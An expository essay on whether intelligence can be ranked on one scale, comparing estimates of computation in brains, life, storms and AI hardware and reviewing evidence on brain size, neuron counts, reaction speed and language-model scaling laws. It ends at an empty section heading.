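Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post replying to Kelly, uses baseball to illustrate dominance. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, among other things. Every major-league centre fielder does all of these better than the post's author, and so is a better player, even though the position requires many skills. A reader objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. The objection is reasonable, because nobody can check for dominance without a list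 of abilities.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies several arguments against superintelligence by applying them to size. One mock argument is that "human-level largeness" could mean a person's height, weight, volume, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". According to this argument, there are infinitely many such measures, and any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others, so the idea of a machine larger than a person makes no sense. The argument fails because a cargo ship, for example, is larger than a person on any measure anyone would use. The paper appeared on 1 April, a few weeks before Kelly's essay, but the same objection applies to his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

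The parody shows that a comparison can be meaningful without a single measure, but not that a machine will ever exceed human thought as greatly as a cargo ship exceeds the human body in size. Length, volume and weight tend to increase together because of geometry. Doubling every dimension of a machine, for example, multiplies its volume by eight. No such simple rule guarantees that a machine that improves at language also improves at navigation.

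Dominance is unlikely when abilities are unrelated. If two agents are equally likely to come first on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that one of them wins every test is one in four with three tests and about one in 500,000 with twenty. Dominance is much more likely if abilities rise together or if one agent is far ahead on most tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to be disastrous, accept that intelligence has no single dimension. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they write that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, but that people are still far ahead of chimpanzees and a similar gap could open between AI and people. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an article in the newsletter AGI Friday, makes a similar argument. It concedes that people are probably not smarter than chimpanzees in every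 way, but argues that the exceptions stop mattering at some point, since chimpanzees now survive only because people let them. This is no longer an argument from dominance, because it gives much more weight to the abilities that let people reshape the world. That weighting isn't arbitrary for judging who has power over whom, but it measures power, which need not be the same as intelligence.

In a 2009 essay, Bostrom describes intelligence as a "panoply" of capacities that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. His definition of superintelligence covers only "virtually all domains of interest", so a machine that was worse than a squirrel at finding acorns could still qualify. The definition requires choosing which domains to include, but that choice is easier to defend than a choice of weights to combine them into one score, because anyone who thinks the list is too short can add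 tasks and see whether the machine still does better than humans.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributed to Bostrom the view that intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that this was stronger than anything Bostrom had claimed. The reply seems right about Bostrom's definition, but he does use a scale when he describes how a superintelligence might come about. Kelly points out that the book draws intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which a machine first reaches a human baseline and later matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity.

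Pluralists can also accept that dominance is a coherent idea but doubt that it will happen. Kelly predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people, just as no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. The comparison seems weaker now than it did in 2017, since one language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, while few machines can run, lift and cut. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines with superhuman strengths and surprising weaknesses, which they think are much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. They argue that AI systems work so differently from brains that people will probably keep some advantages. This is plausible, but a difference in design alone doesn't determine how many advantages people will keep or how important they will be.

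### What pluralism still rules out

Even if a machine dominates people, pluralists can deny that it is some number of times more intelligent. D's total is about 1.6 times A's with equal weights and about 1.8 times with navigation counting double, and neither figure is more correct. Kurzweil's "one billion times" therefore can't be an amount of intelligence. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence also can't grow exponentially unless there is a single quantity to plot. Kurzweil made a more modest claim when he wrote to Kelly that AI improves by levels, and that each further level takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms.

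A machine also won't reach "human-level intelligence" at one definite moment. It could overtake people at arithmetic, chess and translation in different decades. There may be a date when it first outperforms people at every task on a given list, but a longer list would give a later date, or none. AGI Friday compares finding such a date to naming the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. The lack of an exact date doesn't mean the change never happens.

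Pluralism also rules out judging a system's overall intelligence from a single test. In people, a high IQ score may go with other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same in a language model. They reason similarly about failures. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. A mistake that no person would make may still matter a great deal in some uses, such as driving.

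The amount of computation is also a single number, so on this view it can't measure intelligence as a whole, though it might predict each ability separately. A weighted total ranks D first whenever D dominates, but the number of operations may not, because D might use a better method and perform fewer operations than A.

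## Whether computation can be counted alike in brains, machines and nature

Ranking agents by how many operations they perform requires a way of counting that works for all of them. Unlike a chip, the brain wasn't designed around a fixed set of steps, so anyone counting its operations has to decide which of its events are operations. The most general answer comes from physics, where every change of state can count as an operation.

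### Physical limits on computation

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates the maximum speed of a computer under the laws of physics. An elementary operation takes a system from one state to a distinguishable one, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), so its limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd calls a one-kilogram machine that reaches this limit the "ultimate laptop". It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

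The limit depends only on energy. Dividing the energy among more components slows each of them down and leaves the total unchanged. Ranking things by this limit is therefore the same as ranking them by weight. A 1.4-kilogram brain and 1.4 kilograms of sand could each perform at most about 8 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) applies the same reasoning to everything we could have observed since the big bang and gets about 10¹²⁰ operations, the figure Özkural used. This is an upper bound on the operations a computer made of all that matter could have performed, and a lower bound on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. Lloyd also considers a third interpretation, which he regards as more controversial, that the universe has performed these operations, mostly by "computing" its own evolution as particles move and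 interact. Only this interpretation implies that storms and stones compute, since the two bounds would hold even if hardly anything in the universe did.

Another limit, shown by Rolf Landauer in 1961, is that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* reports a 2017 finding by Chris Kempes and colleagues that cells use energy within a factor of ten of this limit to add one amino acid to a protein.

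Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can tell the input from the output. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with reversible operations, such as NOT. Landauer's bound therefore limits how many bits a brain or chip can erase with a given power supply, but not how many operations it can perform.

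### Estimates for all life

Most estimates of life's computation count only neurons, which leaves out plants, fungi and microbes. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, estimates that the neurons of all animals together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. He then counts a different kind of operation, changes of state in the protein fibres of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. His group found evidence that many molecules in these fibres can share one ultraviolet photon and release it much faster than a single molecule would. Kurian allows up to 10¹³ operations per second per fibre and 100 fibres per cell, which gives about 10⁴¹ per second for all eukaryotes.

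The experiments concern how the fibres emit light, so it remains open whether cells use that light to process information. Kurian's figure of 10⁴¹ operations a second would also require about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, if each operation used up one photon of the kind he describes. The figure can therefore be an upper limit on what the fibres could do, but it is hardly an estimate of what they are doing.

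Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, tried to verify Kurian's results and got very different ones. They count "bio-ops", each of which is the formation or breaking of a chemical bond in a living process. Photosynthesis captures 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, and they assume a bio-op takes between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Dividing the power by the energy per operation gives roughly their figure for all life, 10³³ to 10³⁵ operations a second. Kurian's figure is at least a million times as high.

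Kurian gives totals of 10⁴⁰ and 10⁶⁰ operations for the whole history of life. Lloyd and Reilly wrongly attribute the lower total to the light-sharing fibres and the higher one to the entire mass-energy of living things. In Kurian's paper, the lower total comes from neurons and the higher one from the fibres. The higher total also looks too large, since his rate multiplied by the age of the Earth gives less than 10⁵⁹.

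A third count treats copying DNA into RNA as computation. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* calculates that if cells copied all the DNA on Earth at once, at 30 letters a second, they would perform about 10³⁹ operations a second. Copying each letter forms at least one chemical bond. Even at 0.1 electronvolts per bond, copying at that rate would take about a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so cells can't be copying more than a small part of their DNA at a time. The paper presents its figure only as potential computing power and notes that the amount of active DNA is unknown.

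Some estimates do agree. *Life's Energy and Information* cites one by Gorshkov of 10³⁵ bits per second, the top of Lloyd and Reilly's range. But Gorshkov also started from the energy of photosynthesis, and he assumed life uses close to the minimum energy per bit. The agreement is therefore little evidence that either unit is the right one.

### One body and its brain

Lloyd and Reilly make an error in their figures for a single person. They assume that a body uses about 100 watts and that 1 to 10% of this, or 1 to 10 watts, goes directly into bio-ops. At 1 electronvolt per operation, 1 watt powers about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and at 0.1 electronvolts per operation, 10 watts powers about 6 × 10²⁰. Lloyd and Reilly give a range of 10²⁰ to 10²². The top of that range would take at least 160 watts, more than the whole body uses.

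The error affects their claim that the brain performs at most a few percent of the body's operations. They count the brain's operations by counting neurotransmitters, the molecules that carry signals between neurons across junctions called synapses. They assume 10¹¹ neurons that fire ten times a second, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 molecules per synapse, which makes 10¹⁹ operations a second. With the corrected range for the body, the brain's share is between about 2% and 160%. A share above 100% is impossible, so some of the inputs must be wrong. If every operation took half an electronvolt, the energy they give for a neurotransmitter, the share would be 8% to 80%.

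The two counts are also defined differently. The body's total includes every kind of bond, while the brain's includes only those that involve neurotransmitters. Applying the body's method to the brain would make its share about a fifth, simply because it uses about 20 of the body's 100 watts.

Lloyd and Reilly's comparison with machines has a similar problem. They claim that American data centres use about half a terawatt, ten times the energy Americans consume in food, and that one human body still has more processing power than all the world's data centres. But the 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report they cite puts the data centres' consumption at 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts, which is one twenty-fifth of their figure. Half a terawatt is closer to the average for all electricity use in the United States. At 100 watts each, 340 million Americans consume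 about 34 gigawatts in food, so the data centres used less energy than Americans ate. Lloyd and Reilly's own notes put the power use of all the world's computers at about a tenth of a terawatt.

The claim about processing power is also doubtful. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the world's computers perform 10²⁰ to 10²² logical operations a second, and the corrected range for a body overlaps only the bottom of this. Even if a body did perform more operations, it isn't clear what that would mean, because much of its total consists of digestion, repair and growth, and digesting more food does not make a person more intelligent.

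### How far the figure for a brain can move

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, approaches the matter differently. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He considers four methods:

- The mechanistic method models the brain's parts. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
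- The functional method starts from a machine that does the work of one part of the brain and scales up. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, based on the retina, is an example. The results vary widely with the machine and the scaling.
- The limit method uses Landauer's bound. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP's worth of work erases at least one bit, this is also a ceiling in FLOP/s.
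- The communication method infers the brain's computing power from how much information its parts exchange. Carlsmith didn't get a firm figure from it.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that a computer has less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give a much higher estimate for the brain, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

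The computation needed to match a brain's performance may be very different from the computation the brain does. A pocket calculator matches a person at long division with a tiny fraction of the operations her brain performs. The table lists both kinds of estimate alongside the physical limits. Some rows are simple calculations from the inputs above.

| Operation | Per second, for one brain | Basis |
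|---|---|---|
| Computer instruction worked through by hand | Under 1 | Moravec |
| Firing of a neuron | 10¹² | Lloyd and Reilly's inputs |
| Signal crossing a synapse | 10¹⁵ | Lloyd and Reilly's inputs |
| FLOP in a program that matches the brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith's mechanistic method |
| Release or binding of a neurotransmitter molecule | 10¹⁹ | Lloyd and Reilly |
| FLOP, on a high estimate | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
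| Erasure of a bit | At most 7 × 10²¹ | Landauer's bound at 20 watts |
| Change of state in a protein fibre | At most 10²⁷ | Kurian's inputs, with 10¹¹ neurons |
| Any distinguishable change of state | At most 8 × 10⁵⁰ | Lloyd's limit for 1.4 kilograms |

Even excluding the physical limits and the instructions worked through by hand, the figures differ by a factor of a billion. If every operation counted as one FLOP, a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would equal a thousand brains by the lowest remaining figure and a millionth of a brain by the highest.

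More neuroscience would narrow some of these ranges, but it wouldn't settle which row to use. *The Multiple Paths to Multiple Life* points out that transistors, processors and networks of computers all compute at their own levels, and that nobody thinks only the transistors do. The same could be true of molecules, synapses and neurons. Each level has a legitimate count, but comparing a molecular count for a brain with a chip's FLOP is like comparing the number of letters in one book with the number of chapters in another.

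### What comes out of a brain

One could avoid the choice of level by measuring what a brain produces. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A fast typist types about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

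This figure measures information, not the number of operations. A chess player who chooses among 32 possible moves produces five bits whether she picks at random or thinks for an hour, so the figure doesn't measure the work that the quality of her choice depends on.

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, divides an agent's computing power by the rate at which it can communicate. He gives a desktop computer 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and a connection of 10⁹ bits a second, for a ratio of about 10. He gives a person 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain, and about 100 bits a second, for a ratio of about 10¹⁶. In his view, people can share so little of what they compute that they must each build a model of what others know and want, while computers can share much more.

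A large gap remains even with lower figures for people. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, the human ratio is still 10¹⁴. However, Lawrence measures the two rates of communication differently. The computer's is the raw capacity of a cable, while the person's is an estimate of the information she exchanges by talking or reading. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second conveys only about 200 bits a second to its reader, if each token has four characters. On a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s chip, its ratio would be about 5 × 10¹², much closer to a person's. But the chip could write to many readers at once, and copies of a model could exchange data without putting it into words, so Lawrence's contrast holds better when machines communicate with each other than when they communicate with people.

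### Power converted into brains

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates how much machine computation a civilisation's energy could support. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilisations by the power they command, from that of a planet to that of a galaxy. Sharma's formula is

C = f × P × η

where P is a civilisation's total power, f is the share it gives to computing, and η is the number of operations its hardware performs per joule. C is then its throughput. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Sharma takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic efficiency for AI hardware in 2026. If humanity spent all its energy on computing, it could run 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Dividing this by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, Sharma's central figure for a brain, gives 2 billion "brain-equivalents".

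Actual use is far lower. Data centres used about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024, and Sharma assumes that 5 to 30% of their computing was for AI. After subtracting cooling and other overheads, this comes to roughly 2 × 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP/s, or 200,000 to a million brain-equivalents. A civilisation that could use all the sunlight reaching its planet, about 10¹⁶ watts, and put 1% of it into computing could run 10 billion brain-equivalents, about one for each person.

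Sharma describes the brain-equivalent "as a rough yardstick rather than a claim about minds". This caution is needed because the number of brain-equivalents depends on the least certain figure in the calculation, how many operations a brain performs each second. With the same chips, humanity's energy could support 20 billion brain-equivalents, more than twice the number of people alive, if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second (the count for signals that cross synapses), but only 2 million if it performs 10¹⁹ (the count for neurotransmitters).

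The efficiency of even a single chip also depends on how precise the arithmetic has to be. According to the manufacturer's figures that Sharma lists, Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and ten times as many on 4-bit numbers, partly because each 4-bit operation does less.

The formula also leaves out what the computers are doing. Sharma notes that most of the world's computing goes to tasks such as video and payments. A data centre that streams films could have the throughput of thousands of brains without thinking.

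### Whether a stone can run any program

Some philosophers have argued that there is no fact about which computation a physical system performs. Hilary Putnam argued this in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a program alternates between states A and B for four steps. A stone warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state at each of four moments. If we call its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, the stone goes through A, B, A, B, as the program does. For a longer program, we only need to label more states. Putnam used the argument against a view he had once held, that having a mind means running the right kind of program.

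John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. If Putnam and Searle are right, throughput is meaningless as a property of a brain or a chip, because anyone could say that a stone performs as many operations as they like.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels describe only what the stone happened to do. A computer must also be set up to behave correctly in situations that don't arise. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 if someone had pressed 4 instead of 3, but the labelled stone has no equivalent of pressing a different key. Chalmers found that a stone with a clock and a dial attached could still meet this condition for some very simple programs, so he also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate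 parts of the physical system. Very few objects meet both conditions for a chess program.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that everything performs every computation. But Chalmers accepts that everything performs some computation, and a storm performs a complicated one. The pressure, temperature and humidity in each part of the storm affect the neighbouring parts in regular ways, and different values would have had different effects. The storm therefore meets his conditions for implementing a program that describes its weather.

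Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) sets a stricter standard. A system computes only if it has the function of processing something according to a rule, and only if the rule doesn't depend on what the system is made of. An abacus and a chip can follow the same rule for addition, so both compute. A stomach has a function, but it has to break down actual food, so it doesn't compute. A storm doesn't compute either, because it has no function. This standard doesn't provide a way to measure how much a system computes. Piccinini has also argued, with Sonya Bahar, that brains compute in a way that is neither digital nor analogue, in which case there may be no natural way to convert their activity into FLOP.

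### Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence

Stephen Wolfram takes nearly the opposite view in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His principle of computational equivalence holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication. One of his main examples is Rule 110, which operates on a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that, with the right starting pattern, this rule can act as a universal computer. Lloyd also thinks that most physical systems are capable of universal computation. Wolfram concludes that the weather performs computations as sophisticated as a brain's, and that there is some truth in saying it has a mind of its own.

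The principle is a conjecture, and examples such as Rule 110 don't prove it for storms. Universality also concerns what a system could compute from the right starting point. Nobody can arrange the air in a storm so that it plays chess, and no storm begins in such an arrangement by chance. But if Wolfram is right, brains have no computational power that storms lack. A brain's intelligence must then come from the particular computation it performs, which we can't identify from its sophistication or speed.

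### A storm that out-computes a brain

Suppose a thunderstorm condenses 100,000 tonnes of water in an hour. When a water molecule joins a droplet, it forms bonds with its neighbours and releases a little under half an electronvolt, similar to the energy of a neurotransmitter binding at a synapse. If each molecule counts as one operation, the storm performs about 10³⁰ operations a second. This is 100 billion times Lloyd and Reilly's figure for a brain, and more than ten times the total for all living people.

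Lloyd and Reilly would score the storm at zero, because they count only bonds in living processes. But a hydrogen bond is the same in a cloud as in a leaf, so this restriction has no basis in physics. They have already chosen which operations matter, based on biological function.

The storm example refutes the claim that intelligence is the total amount of physical computation. Anyone who defends that claim must accept that the storm is more intelligent than humanity, although it learns nothing and solves no problems. The example doesn't refute the weaker claim that intelligence requires computation, or Sutton's lesson, which is about research methods.

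A defender of the stronger view can answer that only some computation should count. Piccinini's standard would exclude the storm, but it would include the data centre that streams films and the fast calculators that nobody considers intelligent.

Another option is to count only computation that something can use. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes physical reservoir computing, in which engineers train a network to turn the behaviour of a physical system into an output they want. In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water to tell recordings of the words "zero" and "one" apart. The water did part of the computation, but only because they fed the sounds into it and trained a program to interpret the ripples. By this standard, how much the water computes depends on who is using it. A brain needs no outside user, because it controls a body. That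 distinguishes it from the storm, but we would still have to decide which of the brain's many events to count.

The most promising restriction is to count only operations that help an agent achieve its goals. This would exclude the storm, the digestion of lunch and any wasted steps in a program. But we would have to know how well the agent does at its tasks before we could tell which operations helped, so computation could no longer serve as an independent measure of intelligence.

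Moravec and Carlsmith avoid part of this problem by choosing a level of performance and asking how much computation a machine would need to match it. That amount can fall. In 2009, the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament with a grandmaster-level performance while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's 200 million, which suggests that the amount of computation doesn't measure ability at chess.

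Computation is much easier to count within a single kind of system. Two language models trained on similar chips at the same arithmetic precision use the same kind of operations for much the same purpose. If one used a hundred times as many FLOP in training, it did a hundred times as much of the same kind of computation, and researchers can test whether the extra computation made it more capable.

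## Whether more computation brings more ability in brains and AI models

Researchers can't count the operations of a living brain, so to study whether more computation makes people or animals more intelligent, they use proxies such as brain volume, neuron count, speed and energy use. With AI models, they can estimate training compute itself. The evidence from brains is therefore less direct, but it covers very different kinds of mind.

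### Brain volume and IQ

People with larger brains have slightly higher IQ scores on average. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 brain-scan studies covering more than 26,000 participants in 194 separate samples. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

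IQ scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15). Among people with brains of the same size, the standard deviation would still be about 14.6 points. If you always guessed that the person with the larger of two strangers' brains had the higher IQ, you would be right about 58% of the time, assuming brain size and IQ both follow a bell curve.

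The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51. Later reviews found 0.33, 0.24 and 0.40, and they differed partly because they chose different studies and corrected the results differently. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis with every combination of choices they considered reasonable and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. They suspect that even 0.24 is a bit too high, because researchers are more likely to report strong correlations than weak ones.

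One large study mostly avoids this problem. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) covers 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had scans and at least one cognitive test. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives the correlation in this sample as 0.276. It also notes that men's and women's brains differ substantially in average size, but their average intelligence differs very little, if at all. So other features of the brain must be able to compensate for its size.

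None of these correlations shows that a larger brain causes a higher score, because something else, such as good childhood nutrition, might increase both. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,289 people and used genetic variants to look for a causal effect. People inherit variants more or less at random, so if variants that enlarge a brain region also go with higher scores, the size of that region probably contributes to the scores. The study found such an effect for the surface area of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The method can mislead if the same variants affect intelligence in some other way.

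Breeding animals for brain size is a more direct test. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, studied guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in brain mass relative to body size, with matching differences in number of neurons, and earlier tests had found differences in cognition. However, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* notes that researchers have looked for a similar effect of neuron numbers in laboratory mice and have not found one.

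Brain volume is also a poor measure of computation. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies in which the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, varied at least twofold between people. Pietschnig and colleagues think the weak correlation between brain volume and IQ makes it unlikely that neuron numbers alone explain differences in IQ.

### Neurons across species

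African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, the same ratio that led Good to suggest that some whales might be ultraintelligent. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in one adult male, compared with a human average of 86 billion. But 251 billion of those neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number, although it weighed twice as much as a human cortex.

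Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. This fits the view that elephants are less intelligent than people, but the researchers had previously proposed counting neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, which would put elephants far ahead. They suggest that the elephant's extra neurons process signals from its trunk or from very low-pitched calls. That is plausible, but it means they used an existing belief about elephants' intelligence to decide which neurons to count.

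Whales provide another test of whether the number of cortical neurons tracks ability. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, reported that the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has more neurons in its neocortex (the largest part of the cortex) than any previously studied mammal, including humans. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* disputes this, because an earlier analysis of related animals predicts less than a tenth of that number.

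| Animal | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | About 8 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 13 billion (disputed) |
| Harbour porpoise | 15 billion (disputed) |
| Pilot whale | Over 37 billion counted, about 3 billion predicted |

The disputed counts come from stereology, in which researchers count cells in small samples of tissue under a microscope and estimate the total from those counts. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues instead dissolve the tissue and count cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. If the high count for the pilot whale is right, either pilot whales are more intelligent than people in ways nobody has noticed, or a species with more cortical neurons isn't always more intelligent.

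Neuron counts explain birds' abilities better than brain size does. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that crows and their relatives perform about as well as primates with much larger brains. They also have similar numbers of neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

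Comparisons between species rely on tests that people design, which may suit primates better than whales. Neurons are also not a standard unit. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that the average neuron in an elephant's cortex, including its branches, is 10 to 40 times as large as in other mammals. Counting synapses instead of neurons could change the ranking. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that the evidence for neuron counts is ambiguous even among primates, the group researchers have studied most.

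### Reaction speed

People who react faster also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people in the west of Scotland. In the simple task, participants pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared. In the four-choice task, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen. Reaction times correlated negatively with test scores, meaning that shorter times went with higher scores.

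| Age | Simple reaction time | Four-choice reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | −0.32 | −0.53 |
| All ages together | −0.36 | −0.58 |

The correlations are stronger for all ages together than for any single age, because older people are on average slower and score lower. Studies that mix ages can therefore exaggerate the link between speed and intelligence. The intelligence test also rewarded speed directly, because it had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit.

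The pattern changes on hard problems without a time limit. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed the results of 1,176 young adults on 24 increasingly hard pattern puzzles. High scorers reached correct answers faster than low scorers on the first eight puzzles, but more slowly on the other sixteen. This may be because low scorers who get a hard puzzle right are more likely to have made a quick, lucky guess. Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 participants' brains, in which slower decisions were more often correct. The models show how a trade-off between speed and accuracy could arise, but it may arise differently in real brains.

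These results suggest that intelligence depends on more than the brain's speed. If a brain works at a fairly steady rate, someone who spends twice as long on a puzzle performs about twice as many operations. High scorers may therefore use more total computation on hard puzzles, even if their throughput is no higher. Schirner and colleagues note that training people to process information faster doesn't improve their results on tasks they haven't practised, which is evidence that speed isn't the cause of intelligence.

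### Energy use

According to the neural efficiency hypothesis, more intelligent people use less brain energy on the same task. The hypothesis comes from work by Richard Haier, who initially found correlations of −0.48 to −0.84 between test scores and energy use in different parts of the brain. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of 54 later studies, of which 29 supported the hypothesis, 16 had mixed results and 9 contradicted it.

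Dunst and colleagues suspected that high scorers' brains are less active because the same task is easier for them. They scanned 58 people, 28 with an average IQ of 93 and 30 with an average IQ of 123, while they completed number series. One medium item was 16, 10, 15, 30, 24, 29, where the next number is 58 (subtract 6, add 5, double, and repeat). Dunst and colleagues gave the lower-scoring group easy and medium items and the higher-scoring group medium and hard ones, chosen so that each group would get about 80% of its easier set and 50% of its harder set right.

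Both groups attempted the medium items, and they differed in performance and brain activity. When the items were equally difficult for each group, Dunst and colleagues found no difference in activity, though with only 58 participants they could have missed a small one. The scanner also measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate activity only roughly and can't show how many operations a brain performs. Still, the results make it doubtful that intelligent people's brains are simply more active or less active, because activity seems to depend on how difficult a person finds the task.

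### Scaling laws for language models

In AI, the most systematic evidence that computation brings ability comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to the resources used to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as training compute rises. By their formula, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by about a tenth, provided the developer chooses a suitable model size.

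Training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the number of tokens in the training text. Six times the product of these two numbers is a good estimate of the compute in FLOP. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Both used between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but Chinchilla did better on most tests, so training compute alone did not determine ability even within one company.

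Predicting the next token is also only a way to train models for other tasks, such as answering questions. Models with lower prediction error usually give better answers, but the formula for the error doesn't give the size of that improvement.

### Computation and test scores in 809 models

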